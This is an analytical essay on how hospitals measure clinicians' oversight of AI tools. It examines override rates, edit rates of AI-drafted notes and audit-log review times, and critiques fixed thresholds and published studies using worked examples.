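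The left-in-red rate has a basic flaw as a measure of oversight because it counts every red warning as correct. Clinicians get a perfect score if they obey every warning and a worse one if they rightly ignore a mistaken warning. By the end of the study, the tenth of clinicians with the lowest rates had reached 0%, which may mean that they were excellent clinicians or that they simply obeyed the warnings.

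The physicians who rated the visits found a diagnostic error in 46% of those whose final diagnosis check was red and in 21% of those where it was green. Red warnings were therefore informative, but the physicians saw no diagnostic error in more than half of the visits that ended with one. For the choice of tests, the error rate was about the same in red visits (29%) and green ones (31%). However, when two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

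Penda's left-in-red rate also omits yellow warnings. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a baby with a fever and a stuffy nose whose clinical officer suspected a cold. She saw a yellow box with a recommendation to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a whoosh, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Ignoring the box would not have changed the left-in-red rate.

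WEMU also reports on a later randomised trial of AI Consult covering nearly 10,000 patient encounters. Six Kenyan family physicians judged that clinicians with the tool made better diagnoses and treatment plans, but the researchers found no statistically significant difference in treatment failures, such as death or unresolved symptoms. One of the researchers estimated that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

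### Published rates that do not describe clinicians at work

Some published "override rates" are not based on clinicians' decisions. In *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025), a language model produced diagnoses from 6,689 archived hospital records dating from 2001 to 2012. The researchers calculated a score for each diagnosis and labelled it "overridden" if the score fell below a threshold they had set. No clinician accepted or rejected any of the diagnoses, but the paper reports the results as clinicians' overrides, falling from 99.3% of diagnoses when the AI's stated confidence was 70–79% to 48.1% at 80–89% and 1.7% at 90–99%.

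The score combined the model's stated confidence, the diagnosis's similarity to the one in the record, and its length. High-confidence diagnoses had fewer "overrides" largely because confidence raised the score. The rule could even accept a wrong diagnosis. When the model rated its own explanation as highly transparent, the threshold was 0.55, and the weights were 0.5 for confidence, 0.3 for similarity and 0.2 for length. A fully confident diagnosis of suitable length, with a similarity of only 0.1, would score

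0.5 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.73

and pass easily. The fall in the overall rate from 87.64% to 33.29%, which Yu and colleagues present as a gain in clinician acceptance, came from their own adjustments to the scoring.

The paper also misreports a number. It lists 390 overrides out of 2,298 in the highest confidence band, which is 17.0%, but prints the rate as 1.7%. The totals elsewhere in the paper leave about 40 overrides for that band, so the count is probably wrong and the percentage right. Either way, the rate was generated by a formula and can't show how doctors respond to displayed confidence.

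A high agreement rate can mislead in a similar way. *Guiding Antibiotic Therapy with Machine Learning* (Gómez de la Torre, Frenkel and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists agreed with an antibiotic tool's advice in 87.8% of cases. The 65 specialists were answering a survey about written cases with the tool's advice in front of them, not treating patients, although the paper's subtitle refers to real-world applications. Several of the authors work for the tool's maker.

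### What moves the rate apart from vigilance

The tool's accuracy directly affects the override rate, even when the clinician's vigilance stays the same. Clinician A in the earlier example catches 80% of errors and wrongly overrides about 1% of right outputs. A's override rate is about 17% with a tool that is right 80% of the time and about 2% with one that is right 99% of the time.

Override rates also depend on the mix of patients and alerts. In a study by Ahn and colleagues, cited by Poly and colleagues, doctors overrode 94% of drug-interaction alerts in the emergency department and 57% on general wards. Emergency patients often need a drug at once and may take it only briefly, which could justify more overrides. The two departments also have different staff and workloads, so the gap alone can't show whether either group was careless.

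Senior doctors may override more because experience helps them recognise bad advice, or because they are used to doing things their own way. Slight and colleagues' data give some support to the second explanation. Among overrides that the researchers had judged appropriate, staff physicians did what their stated reason implied in about 47% of cases, compared with 75% for other prescribers, who were generally less experienced. The comparison did not account for other differences between the groups, and it measured follow-through, not how often each group overrode advice.

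The confidence scores an AI system displays probably affect the override rate as well. Yu and colleagues cite breast-cancer research by Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) in which high scores increased clinicians' trust but also led to over-reliance and poorer diagnostic accuracy. Low scores reduced trust and slowed decisions. A software update that raised the displayed scores could therefore lower the override rate even if the advice stayed the same.

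Clinicians also respond to how much work each choice involves. Overriding a drug alert usually takes a click or two, while accepting it may mean finding another drug and explaining the change to the patient. Diagnostic AI can reverse this. In Toro-Tobon's thyroid example, a doctor who overrides the cancer warning has to complete paperwork, take on legal risk and reassure the patient, while one who accepts it only has to order a biopsy. The high override rates for drug alerts are therefore a poor guide to how often doctors will override an AI reading of a scan.

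Hospitals can change how much effort an override takes, and this changes the override rate. Slight and colleagues describe a class of life-threatening interaction alerts that doctors could not bypass without stopping one of the drugs, so the override rate for those alerts was zero by design. Requiring a written justification for each override may also lower the rate, but the figures won't show whether clinicians stopped making bad overrides or good ones.

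### Rates near zero and falling rates

An override rate near zero can mean that clinicians are rubber-stamping outputs, approving them without checking, or that the tool is almost always right. If a tool is right 99% of the time and a clinician sees 200 of its outputs, there is about a 13% chance that none of them is wrong, in which case a perfect overseer would override none.

A low rate becomes much more informative once the hospital knows how often the tool is wrong. Clinicians can't have caught more errors than they made overrides, so

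d ≤ override rate / (1 − a)

where a is the share of outputs that are right. If a tool is wrong 10% of the time and clinicians override 2% of its outputs, they catch at most 20% of its errors, even if every override is correct. The suspicion is then justified. But the hospital needs an independent estimate of the tool's error rate in its own patients, and the developer's published accuracy may not apply to them.

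A falling rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose clinicians catch 80% of errors and wrongly override 1% of right outputs, with a tool that is right 90% of the time. Their override rate is 8.9%. It could fall to about 5% in two ways:

| | Tool right | d | f | Override rate | Errors let through per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 80% | 1% | 8.9% | 20 |
| The tool improves | 95% | 80% | 1% | 5.0% | 10 |
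| Automation bias grows | 90% | 40% | 1% | 4.9% | 60 |

In the last two rows, a safer service and a much more dangerous one have nearly identical override rates. The rate can also fall because of better training, a change in patients, or the removal of a type of alert that clinicians nearly always override.

Penda's results include a fall of this benign kind. As the left-in-red rate dropped, clinicians with the tool also received fewer initial red warnings. The share of their visits whose first check was red in at least one category fell from 45% to 35%, while the share in the silent group stayed at 45% to 50%. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool flagged them. The steady rate in the silent group makes it unlikely that a change in patients or in the tool caused the fall. Most hospitals have no such comparison group, so they would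 need experts to re-examine a sample of the outputs that clinicians accepted.

### The 5% threshold

Despite these problems, some sources still publish fixed thresholds. Censinet, which sells risk-management software to healthcare organisations, says on its website that override rates under 5% in complex tasks could indicate automation bias. It credits the figure to *The Physician AI Handbook* and cites no study that tested it.

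A universal 5% cut-off can't work for tools of different accuracy. If a tool is right 97% of the time, a perfect overseer overrides 3% of its outputs and triggers the warning for rates below 5%. If a tool is right 85% of the time, clinicians who catch only 30% of its errors and wrongly override 1% of its correct outputs have an override rate of 5.4% and don't trigger it.

A hospital could instead calculate a minimum override rate from its own data. If a reviewed sample shows that 8% of a tool's outputs are wrong and the hospital wants clinicians to catch at least 80% of those errors, the override rate has to be at least 0.08 × 0.80, or 6.4%. A lower rate over a long enough period means that clinicians are missing the target, but a higher rate doesn't prove that they are meeting it, because some overrides may be of correct outputs. The hospital also has to recalculate the minimum whenever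 the tool or the patient population changes.

### Separate rates and recorded reasons

Breaking the override rate down by alert type can reveal differences that an overall rate hides. Doctors in Riyadh overrode 91% of drug-allergy alerts, close to the 95% rate for all alerts, but Alsaidan and colleagues judged only 62% of the allergy overrides they sampled appropriate. They judged all 18 sampled overrides appropriate for alerts suggesting a switch from an injected drug to a tablet. The allergy alerts need a safety investigation, while the alerts about switching to tablets may only need to be turned off.

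Kirchhoff and colleagues recommend separate rates by specialty, ward, seniority and professional role. They argue that a senior specialist who overrides most alerts may, for example, be receiving unspecific ones, while a junior doctor who accepts most alerts may need training. Their article is a proposal with no new patient data, and two of its authors work for a company that makes diagnostic software.

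Override rates are also less certain for smaller groups. A clinician who overrides two of 40 outputs has a rate of 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 17%. A ranking of clinicians by rates this uncertain would mostly reflect chance.

Recorded reasons could help distinguish considered overrides from reflexive ones if clinicians gave informative reasons. In Riyadh, the most common choice, at 43.3% of overrides, was "physician approved override", which only restates that the doctor overrode the alert. Doctors chose "no overridden reason selected" for another 37.7%. They typed an explanation in fewer than 1% of cases, and 68% of those entries were meaningless characters such as "Gjgfh".

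Doctors may have had a reason for overriding an alert even if they didn't record one. Slight and colleagues read the patients' notes for 80 overrides of drug interaction alerts that doctors had marked "other" without explanation, and found a possible justification for 70 of them. Often the patient had taken both drugs together before.

Doctors who give a sensible reason for an override may not act on it. Slight and colleagues checked 121 appropriate overrides in which the doctor had chosen "will monitor as recommended" and found that only 43 (35.5%) had orders for the monitoring within the required time. Of all 496 overrides in the sample, 338 looked appropriate at first, but only 214 (43%) were appropriate and followed by the intended action. Many of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed accepted "will monitor" as a good reason for an override, so some of those studies' estimates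 of appropriate overrides may be too high.

The most useful reasons for an override are those a hospital can check against the patient's records. "Will monitor" implies a blood test by a certain date, and "patient has already tolerated combination" implies an earlier prescription. A computer could look for both. But a hospital that asks for reasons only when clinicians override the system learns nothing about the wrong outputs they accepted.

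## How much of an AI draft the clinician changes

For drafted text, hospitals and researchers use the edit rate, the share of words changed, because logging a draft as simply accepted or overridden doesn't record both what the doctor kept and what the doctor corrected. For example, a doctor may keep forty statements in a drafted note, correct two, delete one and add three before signing.

*Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) analysed 74 official documents that bear on AI scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the note. Those that directly address scribes treat the clinician's check as the central safeguard. Atiku concludes that they do not specify this check in enough detail, and calls for a standard of reasonable verification and protected time to carry it out.

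### Counting changed words

UC Davis Health, a Californian hospital system, got its edit data from the company that supplied its scribe. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, give the company's formula:

share retained = 1 − (word-level edits / words in the final note)

The share of an AI draft that the clinician changes is the number of words added, deleted or substituted, divided by the number of words in the final note.

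Suppose a doctor has told a patient to stop taking ibuprofen, but the draft reads "Patient should continue ibuprofen and come back in six weeks." Here are two ways the doctor might edit it:

| Signed text | Edits | Final words | Share changed | Drug instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient should stop ibuprofen and come back in six weeks. | 1 | 10 | 10% | Right |
| Continue ibuprofen. Review in six weeks. | 5 | 6 | 83% | Still wrong |

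If a clinician corrects one word in a 400-word AI draft so that a patient stops taking a drug, the measured change is 0.25%. A clinician who changed eight other words but missed that error would score eight times as high, and the patient would keep taking the drug.

The formula can also mislead because it divides by the length of the final text. If a doctor cuts a 300-word draft to 100 words, the 200 deletions make the share changed 200% and the share retained minus 100%. If a doctor only adds 50 words to a 200-word draft, the share changed is 20%, although every word the AI wrote is still there. Taylor and colleagues describe their results as the percentage of AI-generated words changed, which is not quite what the formula measures.

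In some departments, doctors edit AI drafts mostly by adding to them. In the 248 notes covered by *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors added 18,140 words and deleted 2,274. For the median note, they added 50 words and deleted none. Under the company's formula, the share changed would be more than a third, yet the doctors removed only about 5% of the AI's words. Two hospitals that compare edit rates first need to check that they use the same numerator and denominator.

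### The UC Davis pilot

In July and August 2024, 31 physicians who had volunteered for the pilot, 23 of them in family or internal medicine, used the scribe for 7,545 notes. Taylor and colleagues asked each physician to rate 20 drafts, ten on each of two days, for four kinds of error. Most rated fewer, for a total of 356 drafts. The physicians also scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if left uncorrected, with 4 or 5 meaning potentially serious harm.

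| Error in the draft | Share of the 356 drafts | Drafts with a potentially serious error of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 18.0% | 7 |
| Hallucination (something nobody had said) | 11.5% | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion (something said, but recorded wrongly or attributed to the wrong person) | 9.3% | 5 |
| Bias | 1.1% | 2 |

Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained at least one potentially serious error. One included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the doctor's plan, and another recorded diabetes in a patient who didn't have it. The true share may be higher, because the raters were judging drafts of their own visits and any errors they missed were not counted.

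Because of technical problems, the company could supply edit data for only 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words, and half of the notes fell between 2.5% and 21.9%. They left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

The article does not report whether the edits removed the errors that physicians had rated, so it can't show whether the physicians who edited least also let the most errors through. The 5.3% describes drafts before editing, and nobody knows how many of those 19 drafts were signed with a serious error still in them. A physician who averages 1.9% may be fixing every dangerous line in a few words or may hardly be reading the drafts.

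The physicians found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they rated, but they left only 14.9% of the notes in the other sample untouched. Roughly, if the two samples were alike, physicians edited drafts they would have rated faultless in more than half of all notes. In the extreme case, the ear, nose and throat surgeons gave all 26 of their rated drafts a perfect score, yet in their 21 notes with edit data, the median share changed was 34.4%, about four times the figure for family practice. These are tiny samples from three surgeons, but they suggest that a lot of editing has little to do with catching errors.

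### What clinicians change, and why

In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the AI drafts and signed versions of 200 notes at the University of California, Irvine, written by 73 clinicians in 33 specialties using AI scribes from two companies. A program found 1,804 changes, of which 855 replaced words, 556 inserted them and 393 deleted them. Eight coders grouped the changes into 713 passages and labelled each by subject, using more than one label where needed.

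Clinical content came up most often, with tests, procedures and orders in 40.0% of the passages, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. Terminology changes accounted for 11.6% and language style for 7.2%.

The labels record what an edit was about, not whether the draft was wrong. Changing "cramping" to "cramping at night" counts as a symptom edit even if the draft contained no error. The scheme also had no label for shortening or rearranging text, although Guo and colleagues describe this as one of the five main patterns they saw. It classified changes such as "due to" becoming "likely due to" as style, although such a change can make a definite diagnosis tentative. The 7.2% is therefore a poor estimate of how much editing is cosmetic. The researchers did not check the drafts or the edits for correctness, and they sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so the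 study can't show what clinicians overlooked.

The same group interviewed 30 clinicians at Irvine in early 2026 about why they edit AI drafts. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 17 of the 30 mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record. More of them mentioned specialty detail (25), billing and legal requirements (25), and making the note shorter or more professional (26). These are counts of people, so they don't measure how many edits were made for each reason. The edit rate counts every changed word equally, whether the clinician is correcting an error or meeting an insurer's requirement. For example, one clinician had to remove a spouse's transplant that the draft had assigned to the patient. A neurosurgeon described making sure that notes recorded how many weeks of physical therapy a patient had tried, because insurers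 want to see that before they approve an operation.

### Patient messages

AI tools also draft replies to the messages that patients send through hospital websites. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, began with 146,000 exchanges between primary-care patients and clinicians at an American hospital system. They used about 144,000 to train models and tested drafts on three sets totaling 700 messages. Clinicians did not edit the drafts themselves; a language model compared each one with a reply that a clinician had written separately and estimated how much the clinician would have to delete and add.

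The resulting score combines two shares. Precision, P, is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and recall, R, is the share of the clinician's own reply that the draft already contains:

score = 2PR / (P + R)

The best commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt describing the themes clinicians usually cover, scored 0.26, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as 26% less editing. Its precision was 0.20 and its recall 0.43, so a clinician would have to delete about four-fifths of a typical draft and add more than half of the reply they wanted.

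When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the score was 0.24, so a colleague's competent answer would apparently need as much rewriting as the AI's. The score therefore reflects both errors and ordinary differences of judgement and habit, and a high estimated edit rate is weak evidence that a draft was wrong.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), the university's news report on the study, warns that physicians may spend more time editing AI drafts than they would writing replies themselves. The study did not time anyone, and the report leaves measuring actual editing time to future work. In its best example, which is about content, a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI's draft was about adjusting her diet to the medication, while the physician's reply asked whether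 she might be pregnant. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, compared with 2% for models without special adaptation.

There is less evidence from live use, but it is more direct. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that clinicians in real deployments used between 12% and 36% of the drafts they were offered. In one deployment, only 2.6% of drafts went out with minimal or no edits. In another, physicians kept the pleasantries and rewrote the substance. An edit rate that covers only the drafts clinicians used would leave out most of the drafts in these deployments, including any that a clinician read and rejected as wrong.

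### What an edit count misses

As with the family doctor's unchanged note, an edit rate of zero doesn't show whether anyone read the draft. The edit rate also weights errors unevenly. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to recognise what is absent. Omissions were the most common error at UC Davis. Correcting one means adding a whole sentence, which raises the edit rate sharply, but an omission the doctor misses doesn't affect the rate at all.

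Several of the Irvine clinicians said they now describe examination findings aloud, or summarise the plan at the end of the visit, so that the scribe records them properly. This extra care before the draft exists lowers their edit rate. Comparing the draft with the note as first signed also leaves out later corrections, such as one a doctor adds the next morning after realising that a dose was wrong.

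Specialties also need different things from a note. One Irvine subspecialist complained that the drafts "sounded like an internal medicine doctor", and hand surgeons replaced general descriptions with measurements for individual fingers. A surgeon who edits 30% of a draft may only be turning it into a surgical note, so we can't conclude that the surgeon is more vigilant than a family doctor who edits 8%. Even within a specialty, some of the difference in editing will come from personal taste.

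### Unedited notes as a warning sign

Taylor and colleagues propose that hospitals monitor the shares of notes that physicians leave unedited and edit heavily, to detect changes in vigilance early. This requires no reviewers, and following the trend within one hospital avoids some of the problems of comparing specialties.

A low edit rate is hard to interpret because it is also what the tool's makers and users hope for. Tim Burdick, a family physician who co-wrote the Dartmouth study, guesses that drafts bring a substantial benefit only when physicians edit less than 30% of a message. If the tool gets better, the share of unedited notes should rise.

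The unedited share has two parts, drafts that were fine and drafts that were not:

unedited share = g(1 − s) + (1 − g)m

The share of AI drafts that doctors leave unedited can rise because doctors become careless or because the drafts suit their style better. Suppose 70% of drafts have nothing wrong, doctors edit 80% of those anyway for style or billing, and they leave 3% of faulty drafts untouched. The unedited share is then 14.9%, as at UC Davis. If doctors become careless and leave 30% of faulty drafts untouched, the unedited share rises to 23%. It also rises to 23% if the company instead adapts the drafts to each doctor's style, so that doctors edit only 68% of the drafts with nothing wrong. In the first case, the number of faulty notes that doctors sign untouched rises from 9 to 90 per 1,000 drafts, while in the second it stays at 9.

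The share of drafts left unedited is also easy to manipulate, because a doctor who changes one word in every draft has a share of zero. It proves that some faulty drafts went through unedited only when it is larger than the share of drafts without faults. UC Davis's overall share was far below that level, though an individual physician's might not be.

A sudden rise is still worth investigating if the software and the mix of patients haven't changed. The hospital could compare a sample of the unedited notes with the recordings, starting with notes the doctor had open for only a few seconds. Taylor and colleagues say they are now studying how the company's figures correlate with physicians' ratings, evidence the proposal currently lacks.

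### Weighting edits by the errors they fix

A better measure would start from the errors. Reviewers would list everything wrong with a draft, score each error for severity and check which ones the signed note had put right:

weighted correction rate = severity of the errors corrected / severity of all errors in the draft

A draft might contain three errors of the kinds physicians reported at UC Davis: it wrongly says that the patient should continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug (severity 5), omits an appointment at the spine clinic (1), and includes an irrelevant remark about using a computer (1). A doctor who fixes only the two minor errors has corrected 67% of the errors but only 29% (2/7) of their total severity. The severity figure is a weighted version of the detection rate d, and like d it needs a companion figure, in this case for new errors that the clinician introduces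 while editing. The weights are also a matter of opinion, because nobody has shown that an error rated 5 is five times as bad as one rated 1.

Counting errors before and after review can show how many the review removed, which an edit rate cannot. *For the record* cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

The main burden is reviewers' time. Rating a draft at UC Davis took a median of 38 seconds, but only because the rater had been in the room, and that rater was also the person whose oversight was being assessed. An independent reviewer has to listen to the visit or read a transcript. If that takes 20 minutes per note, and 5.3% of drafts contain a potentially serious error, a hospital needs to review about 940 notes to find 50 such drafts, which takes more than 300 hours. The result is one reasonably precise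 figure for the whole hospital and almost no information about any single doctor. The hospital must also keep recordings long enough to use them, and Atiku notes that scribe products differ in how long they retain data by default. Researchers can avoid searching for errors by writing them into drafts themselves, as in an experiment that gave doctors deliberately wrong message drafts.

A compromise that takes less work is to have software count only edits to drug names, doses, negations, or the words "left" and "right". In the ibuprofen example, it would count the change from "continue" to "stop" if its list included such instructions, and it would ignore the stylistic rewrite. Hospitals could run it on every note. But a doctor whose draft had the correct dose and a doctor who missed an incorrect one would still both score zero.

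## Audit logs and time spent on review

An edit count can't distinguish a doctor who reads a faultless draft from one who signs it unread, but reading takes longer than signing. Hospitals can estimate reading time from the audit logs their record systems already keep. American privacy rules required these logs so that hospitals could check who had looked at a patient's record, according to *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care*. According to *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia*, the logs typically also record where someone signed in and what they printed, and lawyers use them in malpractice cases.

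Researchers have since used the logs in ways that nobody planned. *Using electronic health record audit log data for research* (Kannampallil and Adler-Milstein, 2022) describes measures built from the logs as proxies for behaviour, such as teamwork. Review time is likewise a proxy for checking.

### One decision in seven lines

Suppose a radiologist reads a chest X-ray with the help of an AI tool that looks for collapsed lungs. An invented log of the decision might run as follows:

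| Time | Logged event |
|---|---|
| 10:14:05 | Dr M opens the examination |
| 10:14:06 | AI result appears: "no collapsed lung", software version 3.2 |
| 10:14:09 | Dr M opens the new X-ray at full size |
| 10:14:31 | Dr M opens an X-ray from last March |
| 10:16:58 | Dr M zooms in on the new X-ray |
| 10:17:10 | Dr M accepts the AI result |
| 10:17:16 | Dr M signs the report |

The review time, from the display of the AI result to the decision, was 184 seconds. Dr M opened the image that the AI had classified and an older one for comparison. The AI result appeared three seconds before the full-size image, so Dr M probably did not form an independent opinion first. Dr M signed six seconds after accepting the result, which is long enough to reread a one-line report but not a full page.

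The log does not show what Dr M looked at within the image, whether Dr M would have recognised a collapsed lung, or why Dr M agreed with the AI. A radiologist who traced the edge of each lung and one who trusted the tool because it is usually right could both produce these seven lines. The longest gap, the 147 seconds after the older X-ray opened, could have been spent carefully comparing the two images or taking a phone call.

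### From clicks to active time

To exclude phone calls, analysts try to separate active time from idle time. They choose an inactivity cut-off and treat any longer pause between logged actions as wholly or partly idle. Some analysts drop long pauses altogether, while others count them up to the cut-off. The choice matters a great deal for Dr M's 184 seconds:

| Rule applied to the log | Dr M's active time |
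|---|---|
| Drop pauses longer than 5 minutes | 184 seconds |
| Count at most 1 minute of each pause | 97 seconds |
| Drop pauses longer than 1 minute | 37 seconds |
| Count at most 5 seconds of each pause | 18 seconds |

All these cut-offs are in use. *Association Between Conversational Multitasking and Clinician Work Behaviors*, a 2025 study, excluded pauses over five minutes. Epic, a large American supplier of record systems, uses a five-second cut-off, and *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* applied it to 200,081 physicians. Epic's software would probably record more than 18 seconds for Dr M because it also registers mouse movements and keystrokes, which the invented log omits.

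*Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) reviewed 102 articles based on such logs. Of the 58 that reported active time, only 34 gave a definition or cited an article that did. The supplier Cerner counted time as active if actions were less than 45 seconds apart, or if a minute contained enough keystrokes, clicks or mouse movement. Researchers who made their own measures used cut-offs from 30 seconds to five minutes.

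Short inactivity cut-offs are particularly bad for measuring oversight, because people often read without touching the mouse or keyboard. Researchers in 17 of the articles that Rule and colleagues reviewed warned that their methods might underestimate use of the record, for example by undercounting silent reading. A doctor who clicks often can therefore log more active time than one who studies a scan without touching the mouse.

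Audit logs can also miss time spent reviewing AI-drafted notes. *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*, a 2026 trial, measured active editing time in the record's text editor and excluded everything after the last keystroke, to leave out conversations and phone calls that happened while the editor was still open. That rule also excludes the time a doctor spends silently rereading the whole note after they finish typing.

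Measures of record use also tend to serve other purposes. *Metrics for assessing physician activity using electronic health record log data* (Sinsky, Rule and colleagues, 2020) proposed a set that includes total time, time on notes and time outside scheduled hours. These measures help hospitals study workload and burnout. The set's "undivided attention" measure refers to the attention a patient receives during a visit rather than the attention a doctor gives to the screen.

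### Comparing logs with direct observation

Logs and observers agree well over a whole working day. In *Measuring Electronic Health Record Use in the Pediatric ICU*, Sinha, Stevens and colleagues (2021) compared logs with screen recordings for 31 clinicians in a children's intensive care unit at Stanford. They covered 91 clinician-days (one clinician's use of the record on one date). Median total time was 61 minutes in the logs and 63 in the recordings, with a correlation of 0.98. The two totals differed by no more than 15 minutes on 83.5% of clinician-days.

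The logs and recordings agreed much less closely on active time. Sinha and colleagues got a median of 10 minutes a day from the logs, counting at most one minute of each pause, and 47 from the recordings. The figure from the recordings is probably too high, because the researchers subtracted idle time only if the computer eventually locked itself, which took between five and 15 minutes. The true figure may therefore lie between the two.

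Even so, clinicians with more logged active time tended to have more observed time (correlation 0.72). The logs are therefore useful for comparing groups or following a trend, but much less useful for a rule such as "investigate every review under 60 seconds", which depends on accurate times and not just an accurate ranking.

Errors in log-based timing of outpatient visits are also large compared with the time a clinician might need to review one AI output. Sinha and colleagues cite studies of eye clinics in which log-based visit lengths were within three minutes of the observed length for 77% to 80% of appointments. In a primary-care study they cite, log estimates were two minutes shorter than those of observers in the room and three minutes shorter than those from audio recordings.

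A small average error can hide larger errors in single visits. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* compared logged and observed times in 101 primary-care visits. The average differences for events such as a physician's log-in were close to zero, but their spread from visit to visit was more than twice the average. Positive and negative errors cancel in an average over 101 visits, but not in a measurement of how long one doctor looked at one warning.

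Observation is an imperfect standard too. In *Electronic Health Record Time Allocation Among Primary Care Clinicians*, the observer treated pauses in screen activity longer than three seconds separately, so that study also depended on a cut-off.

Software can now measure activity from screen recordings. *Identifying Electronic Health Record Tasks and Activity Using Computer Vision*, a 2025 study, trained a program on 111 minutes of simulated work and tested it on 86 minutes of real screen recordings. The program assigned time to task types with 94% accuracy. It measured active time better during tasks that visibly change the screen, such as going through test results, than during subtler work such as writing notes. The study's proposal to use different cut-offs for different tasks makes sense, but 86 minutes of recordings is too little to set them. A still screen also doesn't show whether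 the person is reading or has left the room.

Only eight of the 102 articles in the review by Rule and colleagues reported any validation of their audit-log measures, and only one of those compared log-in times with screen recordings. None of the comparisons above tested whether a log can measure how many seconds a clinician spends checking a single AI output.

### Why fast reviews can be careful and slow ones careless

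Even an exact review time would be ambiguous. A clinician can check an AI output quickly because the case is easy, because experience makes the answer obvious, or because they have already seen the evidence. For example, a surgeon may have gone through a scan with a radiologist an hour before the AI result appears in the surgeon's list. The log would then record only a four-second review, even though the surgeon knows the images well.

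Dividing work between clinicians can also shorten the logged time. *Exploration of Electronic Health Record Patterns of Emergency Physicians* points out that when a trainee writes the note, the supervising physician may only have to attest it, so little documentation time appears under the supervisor's name. That time may be equally short whether the supervisor spent ten minutes discussing the patient at the bedside or none at all.

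Most fast reviews could be careful ones, even if careless reviews are usually fast. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 reviews are careless and that 90 of these take under 20 seconds. Suppose also that 270 of the 900 careful reviews (30%) take under 20 seconds because the cases are easy. A hospital that investigated every review under 20 seconds would investigate 360, and three quarters of them would be careful. These proportions are invented, but a hospital would need to know the real ones before it could treat a short review time as evidence of carelessness.

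Long review times are also hard to interpret. The clinician may have taken a call, waited for slow software or left the screen open during a conversation. They may also have struggled with a confusing display and accepted the output anyway.

The best check sometimes takes place away from the computer, where the audit log records it as inactivity. After a sepsis warning, a doctor may go to the bedside, feel the patient's skin and ask the nurse about the last few hours. A one-minute inactivity cut-off would exclude most of that check from the active time. A colleague who stays at the desk and clicks through old laboratory results would appear more diligent in the log.

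Hospitals could learn more from review times by comparing how long each clinician spends on easy and difficult cases. Expertise may explain a low average time, but it is harder to use as an explanation when someone spends the same five seconds on a clear X-ray and on one that two specialists disagreed about. The comparison wouldn't show whether spending longer on difficult cases led to better decisions. Review times also depend on how much time staff have for each case, however diligent they are.

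### When there was no time to read

A short review time is decisive evidence against careful reading when nobody could have read the material that quickly. Adults typically read about 240 words a minute. If the family doctor's draft note was 400 words long, reading it in forty seconds would have required a speed of 600 words a minute. The doctor may have skimmed it for drug names, but almost certainly didn't read every line with care. This inference holds only if the log records when the text first appeared, since the doctor might have read the draft as it appeared on the screen during the visit.

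A stark published example comes from insurance, where doctors were reviewing claims for payment, not treating patients. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), reported for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, describes a system at the American insurer that flagged claims whose diagnosis did not match the tests or procedures Cigna considered acceptable for it. Company doctors then signed the denials. Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that signing off 50 at a time took ten seconds.

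At an ordinary reading speed, a person reads about five words in 1.2 seconds. Because this time is an average, some reviews could have been thorough while most were almost instant, but the thorough ones could have been only a small share. At 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 denials took 100 hours in total. If the doctors had spent one minute on each case they really read, they could have read at most 6,000 cases in that time, or 2% of the total.

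Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the system speeds up payment for routine procedures and that patients are not denied care because the reviews take place after treatment. This doesn't explain how a doctor could review a claim in about a second. The short time doesn't prove that the denials were wrong, though, because a doctor can sign a correct decision without reviewing it.

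### The 60-second rule

Most AI outputs are too short for reading speed alone to show whether a review was meaningful. One alternative is a fixed time limit. *Mandatory Review Workflow*, an online compliance guide to the EU's AI Act, states that operators who consistently take under 60 seconds per case "are unlikely to be performing meaningful oversight" and recommends investigating them. The guide cites no study for the figure, and none of the validation research described here supports it.

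The guide allows different limits for simple and complex cases, and it acknowledges that an investigation may find experienced people making quick, sound decisions. But the 60-second limit is hard to reconcile with the guide's recommendation to prevent users from accepting an output until a minimum time has passed, typically 15 to 60 seconds. In a simple case with a 15-second minimum, someone could wait the required time, take another 20 seconds to decide, and still trigger an investigation unless the hospital had also lowered the 60-second limit. Some clinicians may also just wait out the timer.

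The 60-second minimum seems doubtful for drafted notes. Physicians at UC Davis took a median of 38 seconds to rate a draft for errors. If that time included reading the draft, the rule would have flagged more than half of these deliberate checks. For a long discharge summary, however, 60 seconds may be far too short.

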